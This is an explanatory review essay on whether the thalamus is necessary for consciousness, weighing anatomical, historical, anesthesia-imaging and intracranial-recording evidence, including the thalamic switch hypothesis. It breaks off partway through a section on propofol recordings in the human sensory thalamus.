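# Is the Thalamus Necessary for Consciousness?

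## The thalamus and the question of its necessity

The thalamus is a cluster of nuclei (compact groups of nerve cells) deep in the brain, with one half on each side of the midline. It sits above the brainstem and below the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through it on their way to the cortex, and the cortex sends many signals back. Since the middle of the twentieth century, many researchers have also held that a person whose thalamus stops working loses consciousness altogether.

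Specialists still disagree about whether the thalamus is necessary for consciousness. Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness*, conclude that the thalamus "exerts vital control over conscious state". Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022), in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, conclude that "the thalamus is not necessary for wakefulness". Both reviews accept that stimulating certain thalamic nuclei can rouse an animal, so the dispute is only partly about experimental results. A structure can control something without being necessary for it, and wakefulness may not be the same as consciousness.

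### Anatomy

Anatomists divide the thalamus into at least 30 nuclei. Relay nuclei, also called first-order nuclei, each take their main input from outside the cortex and pass it on to a particular cortical area. For instance, the lateral geniculate nucleus relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex, and the medial geniculate nucleus relays auditory signals to the auditory cortex.

Higher-order nuclei, such as the pulvinar and the mediodorsal nucleus, take their main input from the cortex. Cells in layer 5 of one cortical area, the fifth of six layers counting from the surface, excite a higher-order nucleus, which then excites a different cortical area. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception* traces the first demonstration of this to the mouse, where activity in the primary touch area drove the secondary touch area through a thalamic nucleus between them. Physiologists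 call these strong connections "drivers" because they carry the main signal, while weaker "modulatory" connections only adjust how cells respond. Two areas of cortex can therefore exchange signals through the thalamus as well as directly.

There is also a return path. Cells in layer 6 of the cortex send modulatory fibers down to every thalamic nucleus, and *Bridging the Gap?*, a review of these circuits in psychosis and psychedelic states, describes two opposite effects. The fibers excite thalamic cells directly, and they inhibit them indirectly through the reticular nucleus. This is a thin shell around the thalamus whose cells all release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Traffic in both directions, from thalamus to cortex and from cortex to thalamus, excites the shell, and the shell then damps a wider population of thalamic cells than the one that excited it. (The reticular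 nucleus has nothing but its name in common with the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem that comes up below.)

Nearly every region of the cortex takes part in such loops, according to *An update on the network theory of epilepsy*. The thalamus has far fewer cells than the cortex, so signals from many cortical cells must converge on fewer thalamic cells before spreading out again.

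The central thalamus matters most for arguments about consciousness. It consists of the intralaminar nuclei and the neighboring midline nuclei. The intralaminar nuclei lie inside a thin sheet of white fibers that runs through the thalamus from front to back. *Structural and functional organization of the midline and intralaminar nuclei* (Vertes, Linley and Rojas, 2022) lists the central medial, paracentral and central lateral nuclei in the front group. The back group includes the centromedian nucleus, which is easy to confuse with the central medial nucleus because authors abbreviate both as CM.

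Older anatomists treated the whole region as a "non-specific" relay that projected diffusely over the cortex. Better methods of tracing fibers changed that view. *The intralaminar thalamus*, a review for neurosurgeons, explains that separate intralaminar nuclei influence separate parts of the cortex and of the basal ganglia, which help select and control actions. The old label still fits the region's inputs, because brainstem cell groups that release noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine spread their fibers over the entire intralaminar complex. Whyte and colleagues also distinguish "core" cells from "matrix" cells. Core cells dominate the relay nuclei and act strongly on the middle layers of a limited patch of cortex, while matrix cells dominate most of the intralaminar nuclei and act weakly on other layers over a wide area. Matrix cells could therefore plausibly adjust the state of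 the whole cortex, and much of the modern case for the thalamus depends on them.

### Two firing modes

A thalamic cell that projects to the cortex can fire in two ways, depending on the voltage across its membrane. *Analysis of the role of the low threshold currents IT and Ih* puts the boundaries at about −60 and −65 millivolts. Above about −60 millivolts, the cell fires single spikes at a rate that rises with the strength of its input. This mode, called tonic firing, is usual in waking. Below about −65 millivolts, the cell is hyperpolarized, meaning its inside is more negative than usual, and it fires short, rapid bursts separated by silence.

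The bursts depend on T-type calcium channels, which are inactivated at waking voltages. Inhibition resets them by lowering the cell's voltage, a change called hyperpolarization. The next small rise in voltage then opens them all at once, and the calcium that flows in triggers a volley of spikes. Hyperpolarization also switches on a second current, the h-current, which pulls the voltage back up, so the cell can repeat the cycle without any outside signal. Mild hyperpolarization produces bursts at the rhythm of sleep spindles, the brief runs of waves that mark light sleep. Deeper hyperpolarization slows the bursts to the rhythm of the large slow waves that an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical rhythms) shows in deep sleep and under many anesthetics.

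*Spike and burst coding in thalamocortical relay cells* recounts how recordings from awake animals showed that thalamic cells can burst and relay signals effectively at the same time. Many physiologists had previously concluded that tonic firing means the thalamus is "on" and bursting means it is "off", because they thought a bursting cell could not relay its input faithfully. Deep sleep is accompanied by rhythmic bursting that is sustained and synchronized across many cells, but an isolated burst can occur in a fully awake animal.

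### Why the thalamus came to look indispensable

In the 1930s the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the brainstems of cats at different heights. After a cut between the brainstem and spinal cord, the cortex still cycled normally between sleeping and waking rhythms, but after a cut through the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, it produced continuous sleep-like waves. Bremer supposed that the brain needs a stream of sensory input to stay awake and that the higher cut had removed too much of it.

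Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun undermined that explanation in 1949. According to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, they meant to stimulate a bundle of fibers from the cerebellum to study its effects on the motor cortex, but instead stimulated the reticular formation, which the bundle runs through. The large, slow waves in their anesthetized cats gave way to the small, fast activity of an alert animal. The change appeared in every region of the cortex, and with stronger stimulation it continued after the current stopped. Stimulating anywhere in a zone from the lowest part of the brainstem up to the thalamus had this effect. Destroying the core of the midbrain abolished it, but destroying the midbrain's sides and base did not. Moruzzi and Magoun inferred that a second pathway runs up through the brainstem alongside the known sensory ones, and it became known as the ascending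 reticular activating system.

The thalamus seemed likely to be the last stage of the route to the cortex. In *Ascending Conduction in Reticular Activating System, with Special Reference to the Diencephalon*, Starzl, Taylor and Magoun (1951) drew this inference because the effect covered the whole cortex, and the "diffuse" thalamic nuclei were the obvious structures with connections that broad. They tested the idea in cats, with mixed results. Stimulating the brainstem changed activity most reliably in the lower inner part of the thalamus, and the diffuse nuclei were on the fringe of the area that responded. Stimulating the diffuse nuclei directly did not activate the cortex, except at the nuclei's edges. Some of the brainstem's influence also seemed to reach the cortex by a path outside the thalamus. Later accounts, such as Schwartz and Roth's *Neurophysiology of Sleep and Wakefulness* (2008),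 accordingly describe two branches of the arousal system, only one of which runs to the thalamus. Even so, the simpler sequence from brainstem to thalamus to cortex remained influential.

Grady and colleagues point out that the 1949 method was crude. The stimulating current affected large parts of the brainstem, at 50 to 300 pulses a second, far faster than most brainstem cells fire. A more basic limitation is that the early lesion experiments tested the brainstem rather than the thalamus. Magoun's laboratory later made cats and macaques comatose by damaging the fibers that ascend from the reticular formation, which is good evidence that the upper brainstem is needed for waking. The case for the thalamus's part in the scheme rested on stimulation, recordings and its position along the route.

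### Arousal and awareness

The neurosurgeon John French, who worked with Magoun, extended these ideas to a few patients with long-lasting unconsciousness. According to *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, he was also the first to warn that physicians were using terms for consciousness, sleep and coma in conflicting ways. The warning still applies, and the most important distinction is between arousal and awareness.

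Arousal is wakefulness, which observers judge by eye opening, behavior and brain rhythms. Awareness is having any experience, even one that is not of the surroundings or that the person cannot report. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. Someone in a vivid dream is asleep yet has experiences. The reverse seems to happen in an absence seizure, when the person briefly stares into space, unresponsive, with no visible drop in arousal. Physicians call a lasting version of this pattern the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no behavioral sign of awareness. Patients in a coma keep their eyes closed and cannot be woken. In all these conditions, unresponsiveness (the failure to react to commands or stimuli) does not by itself show that awareness is absent.

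Animal experiments almost always measure arousal, usually by combining an EEG with video and a recording of muscle activity. The EEG is an imperfect measure even of wakefulness, and none of these methods shows whether the cat or rat is experiencing anything. Grady and colleagues' conclusion that wakefulness survives without the thalamus therefore leaves open whether awareness does, and they grant that the connections between thalamus and cortex matter for the contents of consciousness. Their review also assumes that wakefulness is necessary for consciousness. Dreams make that hard to accept, unless "wakefulness" means something broader than being awake.

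Whyte and colleagues instead distinguish conscious state from conscious content. They use "state" for both the level of arousal and the global changes that come with sleep or anesthesia, so readers have to check whether a finding about "state" concerns arousal, awareness or both.

### What "necessary" can mean

The claim that the thalamus is necessary for consciousness could mean that nobody can be awake without it, or that nobody can have any experience without it, awake or dreaming. It could also mean only that certain contents of consciousness depend on it, as sight depends on the lateral geniculate nucleus. This last claim is much weaker, since people who lose their sight do not lose consciousness. The first two claims are independent. An animal that walks about without a thalamus refutes the claim about wakefulness, but someone who thinks the thalamus is necessary for experience can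 reply that the animal is awake and experiences nothing. An EEG cannot rule this out, though it may seem implausible.

It also matters whether the question is about the whole thalamus or a single nucleus. If a brain can be conscious without the whole thalamus, it can be conscious without any one nucleus in it. But a brain that stays conscious after losing one nucleus might not stay conscious after losing them all, because the remaining nuclei may compensate for the loss of one. Schwartz and Roth describe the contributions of the arousal systems as overlapping and redundant. If a single small nucleus proved indispensable, the thalamus as a whole would be too, even if the other nuclei contributed nothing to consciousness.

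Whether a structure seems necessary also depends on how long after the injury the animal is tested. Some of the cats with cuts through the midbrain were unresponsive at first but regained waking rhythms over the following month. The severed connections therefore seem indispensable on the first day but not a month later. Both readings can be right, because an intact brain may rely on a structure from moment to moment and still become able to work without it, given time.

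Even if we knew that the answer to one of these questions was yes, we still wouldn't know whether the thalamus is part of what constitutes consciousness or only something consciousness depends on, like blood flow.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Every weekday, a woman's alarm rings at seven and she wakes up. This correlation does not show that the alarm wakes her, since the sunrise or the neighbor's car might. If a friend sets the alarm off at three in the morning and she wakes up, the alarm is enough to wake her. To test whether it is also necessary, the friend could take out the battery and see whether she oversleeps.

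Brain scans and recordings mostly provide correlational evidence. Thalamic activity may fall as a person loses consciousness because the fall causes the loss, because a quiet cortex has stopped exciting the thalamus, or because a drug acts on both. The thalamic switch hypothesis is that anesthetics cause unconsciousness by suppressing the thalamus, which blocks its exchange with the cortex. Establishing this requires ruling out the other two explanations.

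Stimulating a brain region can show that activity there is enough to produce an effect when the rest of the brain is able to respond, just as an alarm can wake someone who can hear it. It does not show that the region is necessary. Grady and colleagues point out that stimulating any of many brain regions, or even nerves outside the brain, will also arouse an animal, and nobody thinks that each of them is necessary for waking.

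Testing whether the thalamus is necessary for consciousness requires observing what happens when it is lost or silenced. One clear case of a person who has experiences without a thalamus would show that it is not necessary for experience. Patients who lose consciousness after thalamic damage prove less, however many there are, because strokes and injuries are seldom confined to one structure and may also have damaged the brainstem. Experimental lesions raise similar doubts. A surgical cut or an electrical burn destroys fibers passing through a region as well as the cells in it. A lesion can also abolish the behavior that observers use to judge wakefulness while leaving wakefulness itself intact. An animal that stays awake after a lesion proves little if a working part of the structure survived.

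Silencing a brain region with drugs avoids permanent damage, but the results can be hard to interpret. Tiny injections of pentobarbital, an anesthetic, into the upper brainstem put rats into a reversible coma. Yet rats stayed arousable when experimenters destroyed the same region or silenced it with lidocaine or tetrodotoxin, which block nerve impulses. The coma therefore does not prove that the region is necessary for waking. When Grady and colleagues wrote, no one had identified the cells responsible for the pentobarbital effect. Interfering with a region can evidently be more disruptive than removing it, and the same may hold for the thalamus. Slow electrical stimulation of the intralaminar nuclei can bring on absence seizures, and a cortex that receives abnormal rhythms from the thalamus might be worse off than one that receives no thalamic input.

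## Brain scans of anesthetized volunteers and the thalamic switch

Anesthetics act on cells in very different ways. Propofol and most inhaled anesthetics strengthen inhibition by GABA, dexmedetomidine acts on receptors for noradrenaline, and ketamine blocks a receptor for glutamate, a transmitter that excites cells. Yet each can leave a person unresponsive. *Toward a unified theory of narcosis* (Alkire, Haier and Fallon, 2000) proposed a common explanation, the thalamic switch hypothesis, in which the drugs' many effects on cells all converge on the thalamus.

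Their evidence came from positron emission tomography (PET) scans of 11 volunteers under either halothane or isoflurane, two inhaled anesthetics. For these scans, researchers inject a radioactive form of glucose that active brain cells take up and trap, so the scan shows how much glucose each region has been using. Both drugs suppressed the thalamus and the midbrain reticular formation, the upper part of the arousal system that Moruzzi and Magoun described.

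Most anesthetics lower metabolism almost everywhere in the brain, so a fall in thalamic metabolism would mean little by itself. Hudetz (2012), in *General Anesthesia and Human Brain Connectivity*, describes a 1995 study by Alkire's group in which propofol had lowered metabolism by 30 to 70 percent in every brain region by the time volunteers stopped responding. Alkire, Haier and Fallon reported a suppression specific to the two regions, on top of this general fall.

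### How the switch would work

In the proposed mechanism, an anesthetic lowers the voltage of thalamic cells, or hyperpolarizes them. It can do this directly, by increasing the inhibition they receive, or indirectly, by quieting the brainstem cells that normally excite them. The suppression of the midbrain reticular formation fits the indirect route. Once the voltage falls far enough, the cells switch from tonic firing to rhythmic bursts, and signals from the senses and the cortex no longer get through intact. Cortical areas that communicate through higher-order thalamic nuclei also lose that connection. Alkire, Haier and Fallon call this a "hyperpolarization block" and suppose that it also causes the unconsciousness of sleep.

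If the hypothesis is true, chemically unrelated drugs have the same effect because they all push the same cells into the same mode, and anesthesia resembles deep sleep for the same reason. The hypothesis could also explain why people can lose consciousness abruptly at a critical dose, since a gradual fall in voltage would have a sudden effect when enough cells crossed the boundary between the two modes.

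However, PET measures sugar use and cannot detect a cell's voltage or firing mode, so those steps are inferred from the physiology of sleep. "Block" is also too strong a word, because according to Hudetz, the primary auditory cortex still responds to sounds in people too deeply sedated to answer. In one experiment, propofol reduced responses to sound by 40 to 50 percent and abolished only those specific to voices and words. Signals evidently still reach the cortex, so it is more plausible that anesthetics disrupt the continuing exchange between thalamus and cortex than that they stop signals from getting through.

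### Separating the drug from the state

Scans of people given other drugs also showed less activity in the thalamus, but usually in other brain regions too. *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain*, a review, reports that midazolam and propofol both reduce blood flow in the thalamus and in the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, two neighboring areas of cortex near the midline at the back of the brain. Most of the early studies compared people who were awake and drug-free with people who were unresponsive and drugged, so any difference between them could be a side effect of the drug unrelated to consciousness.

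In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to remove this confusion. The team, which included Alkire, gave 140 healthy young men one of four anesthetics at a concentration meant to make half of them unresponsive. Another 20 men received a saline placebo. Every two and a half minutes, a recorded voice asked the men to press a pair of handles. The researchers could compare men who had received the same drug at about the same concentration but differed in whether they responded.

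Propofol, dexmedetomidine and the inhaled anesthetic sevoflurane all lowered relative metabolism across wide areas of cortex, even in men who kept pressing the handles. The difference between responsive and unresponsive men on the same drug was much smaller, and it was common to all three drugs mainly in the thalamus. The table's head counts exclude men whose responses fluctuated too much to classify. Its last column gives the correlation between thalamic metabolism and the estimated share of the tracer that a man's brain took up while he was unresponsive.

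| Drug | Responsive men | Unresponsive men | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 21 | 15 | −0.79 |
| Dexmedetomidine | 13 | 20 | −0.54 |
| Sevoflurane | 5 | 30 | −0.49 |
| S-ketamine | 10 | 7 | 0.16 (not significant) |

This is much better evidence than the original 11 scans, but the drug concentrations were not perfectly matched. In the propofol group, unresponsive men averaged 1.89 micrograms per milliliter of plasma and responsive men 1.65. The difference was not significant after Kantonen and colleagues corrected for testing four drugs, but a test on 36 men can miss a real difference, and propofol is the drug with the strongest thalamic effect. However, thalamic metabolism correlated with propofol concentration at only −0.40, about half as strongly as with unresponsiveness, so concentration is unlikely to fully explain the difference in thalamic metabolism.

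The largest reduction was in the left central medial nucleus, part of the central thalamus. That location would fit a theory based on matrix cells, but the researchers smoothed their images over 12 millimeters, far more than the width of the nucleus, so the scans cannot show that this nucleus mattered more than its neighbors.

A quiet thalamus did not rule out experience either. The researchers managed to interview 40 of the men who had been unresponsive under the first three drugs, and 24 reported dreams or other experiences unconnected with their surroundings. Kantonen and colleagues therefore describe the unresponsive men as "disconnected" from the outside world and do not claim they were unconscious.

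### Whether the thalamus loses contact with the cortex

A thalamus that uses less sugar might still exchange signals with the cortex. Researchers study this exchange by measuring functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in two regions rises and falls together.

In *Impaired thalamocortical connectivity in humans during general-anesthetic-induced unconsciousness*, White and Alkire (2003) reanalyzed PET scans of 11 volunteers, six given isoflurane and five given halothane. They first located the part of the thalamus where relative metabolism had fallen most reliably, which was in the left ventral anterior and ventral lateral nuclei. They then modeled the pathways between this region and the cortex. The links that best explained the waking scans were weaker in the scans taken during unconsciousness. According to Hudetz, the weakened links ran from the thalamus to the supplementary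 motor area, which helps prepare movements, and from there to the primary motor cortex.

The result is weaker than it sounds. Each volunteer had one scan awake and one unconscious, so White and Alkire could not observe two regions changing together within a single brain. Instead, they tested whether people with higher metabolism in one region also tended to have higher metabolism in the other, and they had only 11 people. The affected circuit is also a motor circuit, so its links might weaken in anyone who has stopped preparing to move, whether or not that person is conscious.

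Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen every few seconds, so researchers can correlate signals from different regions of one brain over time. Hudetz describes an experiment in which his group sedated seven volunteers with propofol until they no longer responded to speech. The group correlated the signal from the intralaminar nuclei, the old "non-specific" system, with the signal from the rest of the brain, then did the same for the rest of the thalamus. Propofol greatly reduced the connectivity of the intralaminar nuclei but only modestly reduced that of the other nuclei. Both recovered when the drug wore off, in some regions to above the waking level. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, a review of brain imaging around surgery, describes a related finding, that propofol disturbs the arrangement of core and matrix connections most in cortex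 that is not tied to a single sense.

Other propofol studies disagree. In one that Hudetz covers, the connections between thalamus and cortex survived in people who had stopped responding to speech, although the thalamus's link with the putamen, part of the basal ganglia, weakened. The volunteers were hearing sounds and feeling touches during the scan, which may account for the discrepancy. In another, light sedation strengthened the connectivity between the front of the thalamus and the posterior cingulate cortex. And when Szocs, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans*, divided the thalamus into seven clusters of nuclei and scanned 16 volunteers under propofol, the pulvinar changed most. (Their map puts the central lateral nucleus in a cluster with parts of its neighbors, so it cannot test the central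 thalamus separately.)

These studies used different drugs, measures and maps, so their results should differ somewhat. But the motor nuclei, the intralaminar nuclei and the pulvinar have very different connections. If anesthetics worked through one switch, scans should eventually show it in the same place.

In *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness*, Akeju, Loggia and colleagues (2014) studied volunteers given dexmedetomidine, a sedative that produces a state much like light sleep. They scanned ten volunteers with PET and fMRI together and another seven with fMRI alone. They counted volunteers as unconscious once they kept their eyes closed and did not respond to a request to open them. Metabolism and blood flow fell in the thalamus and in frontal and parietal cortex. Activity remained correlated among the cortical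 regions of the default mode network, which are active together at rest, but became less correlated between those regions and the thalamus, especially in the posterior cingulate cortex, the precuneus and the lower parietal lobe.

Akeju and colleagues conclude that losing this connectivity is "sufficient to produce unconsciousness". If so, the connection would be necessary for consciousness, at least in a healthy adult who loses it suddenly. Their experiment cannot establish that, because it did not separate the loss of thalamic connectivity from other changes in the brain. Dexmedetomidine also acts on the basal forebrain and the cortex, and the volunteers' connections with the cerebellum changed too. The study found no change in connectivity between cortical regions, but with 16 usable scans it could have missed one.

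The recovery scans are more informative. Ten volunteers, still mildly sedated, began to open their eyes and give a thumbs-up when asked. Blood flow in the thalamus and cortex had not risen, but connectivity between the thalamus and the default mode network had partly returned. This supports a version of the hypothesis in which anesthesia disrupts communication. It counts against the version in which anesthesia suppresses activity, because the volunteers were following instructions although their thalamus received no more blood than when they were unresponsive.

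### Ketamine and light sedation

By 2008, Alkire himself had set out two serious objections. In *Consciousness and Anesthesia*, Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi (2008) point out that ketamine raises metabolism across the brain, especially in the thalamus, which suggests that people can become unresponsive without a suppressed thalamus. They also report that sevoflurane can lower relative thalamic metabolism by 23 percent in people who are still awake and responsive, which suggests that suppressing the thalamus doesn't always make people unresponsive.

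The ketamine result has held up. Kantonen and colleagues gave men S-ketamine, one of the drug's two mirror-image forms, and found that thalamic metabolism was no lower in those who stopped responding. The comparison involved only 17 men and could have missed a small effect, but the trend was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Alkire, Haier and Fallon made a universal claim about the "essential common" mechanism of anesthetic unconsciousness, so one exception would be enough to refute it. Ketamine does not refute the narrower claim that propofol works by suppressing the thalamus.

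A defender of the thalamic switch could reply that ketamine is no exception because people under it often have vivid dreams and so are not unconscious, a possibility Hudetz takes seriously. But most of the men Kantonen's team interviewed after the other three drugs also reported experiences. If dream reports are a reason to exclude ketamine, they are also a reason to exclude much of the best evidence for the switch, which would then be evidence about losing touch with one's surroundings rather than losing consciousness.

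A more promising claim is that ketamine disrupts the thalamus's communication without lowering its metabolism. One can change without the other, as happened when the dexmedetomidine volunteers recovered, so an active thalamus might still send the cortex nothing useful. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi similarly suggest that cortical areas may need a thalamic relay to communicate efficiently, in which case consciousness could fail even while the cortex was active. But the evidence for ketamine mostly concerns the cortex. Mashour and Hudetz (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness*, report that ketamine, like propofol and sevoflurane, disconnects frontal from parietal cortex. They also cite experiments on slices of cortex with no thalamus attached, in which ketamine still weakened the connections between cortical cells. A defender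 would have to show that the thalamus adds something to ketamine's direct effect on the cortex.

The natural reply to the light-sedation objection is that suppression matters only past a threshold. A 23 percent fall might leave enough cells in tonic firing to sustain consciousness, while a further fall might not. This idea fits the physiology of the two firing modes and some of the newer data. Kantonen and colleagues found that thalamic metabolism under sevoflurane was lower in unresponsive men than in responsive men. They found no clear thalamic suppression in the responsive men compared with placebo, but that group had only five men.

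Dexmedetomidine fits the idea of a thalamic switch less well. In the same study, the drug had already suppressed thalamic activity in men who were still responding. If people become unresponsive when thalamic activity falls below a threshold, that activity should have to rise back above it before they recover, but Akeju and colleagues' volunteers apparently recovered without such a rise. A defender of the idea can argue that the threshold concerns the firing mode of thalamic cells rather than their overall activity, but PET and fMRI cannot measure firing mode.

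### What an average over minutes hides

Suppose a drug quiets the cortex first, so that cells in layers 5 and 6 stop exciting the thalamus, and the thalamus goes quiet 30 seconds later. In the experiment by Kantonen and colleagues, brain cells took up the tracer over 40 minutes, and the scan produced a single value for each region. The 30 seconds when only the cortex was quiet would be little more than one percent of that time. The scan would look almost identical if the thalamus had gone quiet first, or if the drug had acted on both at once.

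The length of the scan window can also affect which regions stand out. An earlier experiment by the same group used radioactive water, which captures blood flow over a much shorter time, and compared people just before and after they woke at a constant dose. The thalamus stood out in that experiment too, but so did the cingulate cortex and the angular gyri in the parietal lobes. Kantonen and colleagues suggest that the thalamus stood out alone in their own result mainly because their measurement averages over 40 minutes. They infer that the wider network handles the transition while thalamic suppression keeps people disconnected. They may be right, but the averaging could equally have hidden brief changes in the cortex that started the process.

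fMRI is faster without solving the problem. Researchers need several minutes of data to estimate a correlation (Szocs and colleagues used eight), and a correlation between thalamus and cortex is the same whichever of them drives the other. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi therefore turned to electrode recordings, which led them to ask whether the thalamus might be a "readout" of cortical activity and not a switch at all. They still thought it too early to dismiss the thalamus, because an active cortex might not be enough for consciousness without it.

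### The hypothesis in recent reviews

Specialists have largely abandoned the idea of a single switch, but they still consider the thalamus important to consciousness. In 2017, Mashour and Hudetz described the switch as a former proposal and called the thalamus a "multidimensional controller" that affects both how awake people are and what they experience.

Yin, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction*, review two decades of research on how anesthesia begins, much of it in animals. They report that researchers have sped up or delayed its onset by intervening in several regions, including the brainstem, hypothalamus, basal forebrain and cortex. Within the thalamus, they single out the paraventricular nucleus, one of the midline nuclei. The experiments they cite on this nucleus are hard to reconcile, because activating its cells hastened anesthesia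 with isoflurane, while activating a pathway from it delayed anesthesia with sevoflurane. They consider the precise circuits unknown.

Szocs and colleagues say the role of the thalamus is still debated and suggest there may be several routes to unconsciousness, some more prominent than others. If they are right, suppressing the thalamus could be one route, and perhaps the main one for propofol, but the original claim that every anesthetic works this way would still be false.

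## Whether anesthetics change the cortex or the thalamus first

If anesthetics work by switching off the thalamus, the thalamus should change by the time a person loses consciousness, because a later change could not have caused the loss. Electrodes inside the brain can track changes over seconds, which a 40-minute PET scan averages together. But surgeons do not implant electrodes in healthy volunteers, so the human recordings come from patients with Parkinson's disease, chronic pain or epilepsy, whose electrodes were placed where their treatment required.

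### A ten-minute delay in patients with Parkinson's disease

Velly, Rey and colleagues (2007), in *Differential dynamic of action on cortical and subcortical structures of anesthetic agents*, studied 25 patients with Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had already implanted an electrode in each patient for deep brain stimulation, which sends pulses of current into a small region of the brain, and the patients were having a second operation to install the pulse generator. Thirteen received only propofol and 12 only sevoflurane. As the drug took effect, the researchers recorded from one pair of electrodes toward the front of the scalp and from the implanted electrode.

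Three numbers summarized each signal. The spectral edge frequency is the frequency below which 90 percent of the signal's power lies, and the median power frequency splits the power in half. Both fall when large, slow waves replace small, fast ones. The third number, dimensional activation, is a nonlinear measure of the signal's complexity. When the patients lost consciousness, the scalp values dropped sharply while the values from the deep electrode hardly changed, so only the scalp measures could distinguish conscious from unconscious patients.

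The deep electrode's signal, unlike the scalp signal, predicted whether a patient would move when the anesthesiologist put a metal blade into the throat to view the windpipe, so the deep electrode was not simply insensitive. Velly and colleagues conclude that unconsciousness mainly involves the cortex, while deeper structures control movement in response to painful stimuli.

Alkire and colleagues report that the cortical signal changed the instant patients lost consciousness, while the deep signal changed little until ten minutes later. The ten-minute figure is imprecise because the study compared values at only five moments: before anesthesia, just after loss of consciousness, just before the laryngoscope blade went in, just after the breathing tube was in place, and five minutes after that. A change that first appears at one of these moments could have begun at any time since the previous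 one.

### Where the electrode lay and what it measured

Alkire and colleagues call the deep signal "thalamic", but the surgeons had aimed the electrode at the subthalamic nucleus, according to *The sensory thalamus and cerebral motor cortex are affected concurrently during induction* (Verdonck, Reed and colleagues, 2014). This nucleus lies just below the thalamus and belongs to the circuits of the basal ganglia. To pick up thalamic activity, Velly's team measured the voltage between the two contacts farthest apart on the electrode, which probably mixed signals from the thalamus and the tissue below it. The central thalamus is unlikely to have contributed much because it lies closer to the midline.

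The electrode also recorded a field potential, the summed voltage that many cells produce together. Much of it comes from currents at synapses, the junctions between cells, rather than from the spikes that cells send to other regions. Field potentials and spikes sometimes change together. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* (Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) found slow waves in the field potential of monkeys under propofol, about one per second, during which cells alternated between firing and near silence. The researchers could identify this alternation only because they also recorded spikes.

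Single-cell recordings suggest that propofol does affect the region Velly's electrode was aimed at. *Delayed Recovery After Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery for Parkinson's Disease* cites a finding that the drug significantly reduces spiking in the subthalamic nucleus. *The graded effect of propofol in electrophysiology-guided navigation during deep brain stimulation*, an analysis of 583 recordings, also found that firing rates there differed between local anesthesia and propofol. Neither result shows when the firing changed. It may have changed late, as Velly's data suggest, or an earlier change may not have shown up in the three summary numbers.

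An editorial in the same issue of the journal, *The Search for Structures and Mechanisms*, explains how they could have missed it. The deep signal contained sleep-like spindles, which run at about 14 cycles per second (Hz). Drugs that strengthen GABA produce spindles by increasing inhibition. If slow waves grow to 85 percent of the signal's power and spindles supply the other 15 percent, the spectral edge frequency, below which 90 percent of the power lies, stays at about 14 Hz. That value resembles an active region's, although both the slow waves and the spindles are signs of the drug.

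The editorial considers the timing the best evidence for the cortex but doubts that one frontal channel can represent the whole cortex. It adds that the cortex may slow down because it has lost excitation from the thalamus and brainstem. Even if the central thalamus had failed first, Velly and colleagues might have recorded the same sudden change at the scalp and little change at an electrode that was in the wrong place to detect that failure.

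### The thalamus as a readout

Alkire and colleagues used the delay as part of a broader argument that the thalamus might reflect cortical activity without controlling it, as a speedometer reflects a car's speed. Under anesthesia, feedback from the cortex drives most of the thalamus's spontaneous firing. The layer 5 cells that supply much of this feedback are sensitive to anesthetics, so a drug could quiet them and leave the thalamus without excitation. Many of these cells also send fibers to the brainstem's arousal centers. A drug that acted only on the cortex could therefore produce the suppression of the thalamus and midbrain seen in PET scans, which first suggested a thalamic switch.

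Their most direct evidence comes from animals whose cortex had been removed. In these animals, anesthetics no longer had their usual effects on the metabolism and electrical activity of the thalamus. If the drugs suppressed the thalamus directly, they should have done so even without a cortex.

This is good evidence that the cortex accounts for much of the effect in an intact brain, but it may not account for all of it. Removing the cortex deprives the thalamus of one of its main sources of excitation, which may leave little thalamic activity for a drug to suppress. Anesthetics can also act on thalamic cells directly. The 2007 editorial cites an experiment in which halothane hyperpolarized thalamic cells from guinea pigs in a dish, where the effect could not have come through the cortex.

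Alkire and colleagues also cite recordings from patients with epilepsy during REM sleep, the stage in which people have most of their vivid dreams. The cortex looked awake, but the thalamus showed slow waves as if it were in deep sleep. If the patients were dreaming, they were having experiences while at least part of the thalamus was in a sleep-like state. That would be a more serious problem for the thalamic switch than a delay. This argument depends on which nuclei the electrodes reached and whether the patients were dreaming at the time.

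Even if anesthetics always change the cortex first, the thalamus may be more than a readout of cortical activity, because it sends signals back to the cortex. When one cortical area goes quiet, a second may lose input that it normally receives through a higher-order thalamic nucleus. In that case the thalamus would spread the disruption, and protecting the thalamus might preserve consciousness.

### Propofol in the human sensory thalamus

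Verdonck and colleagues recorded from inside the thalamus in three men, aged 33 to 57, who had severe pain from nerve injuries or a stroke. A few days earlier, surgeons had placed an electrode in each man's ventroposterolateral nucleus, which relays touch and other bodily sensations to the cortex. Each man also had an electrode over the motor cortex from an earlier attempt to treat the pain. An anesthesiologist injected propofol over 30 to 45 seconds.

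Between 30 and 45 seconds after the injection began, power increased in both the thalamus and the cortex. The researchers compared the timing in four frequency bands between 1 and 30 Hz. In most cases, the two regions' increases came within ten seconds of each other. The two exceptions were both in the third man, whose cortex led by more than ten seconds. Power above 62 Hz, which the equipment could measure in only two of the men, decreased at about the same time in both regions. A little over a minute after the propofol began, the anesthesiologist confirmed that each man was unconscious and gave him a muscle relaxant. By then, power in the thalamus had changed in at least one frequency band in all three men.

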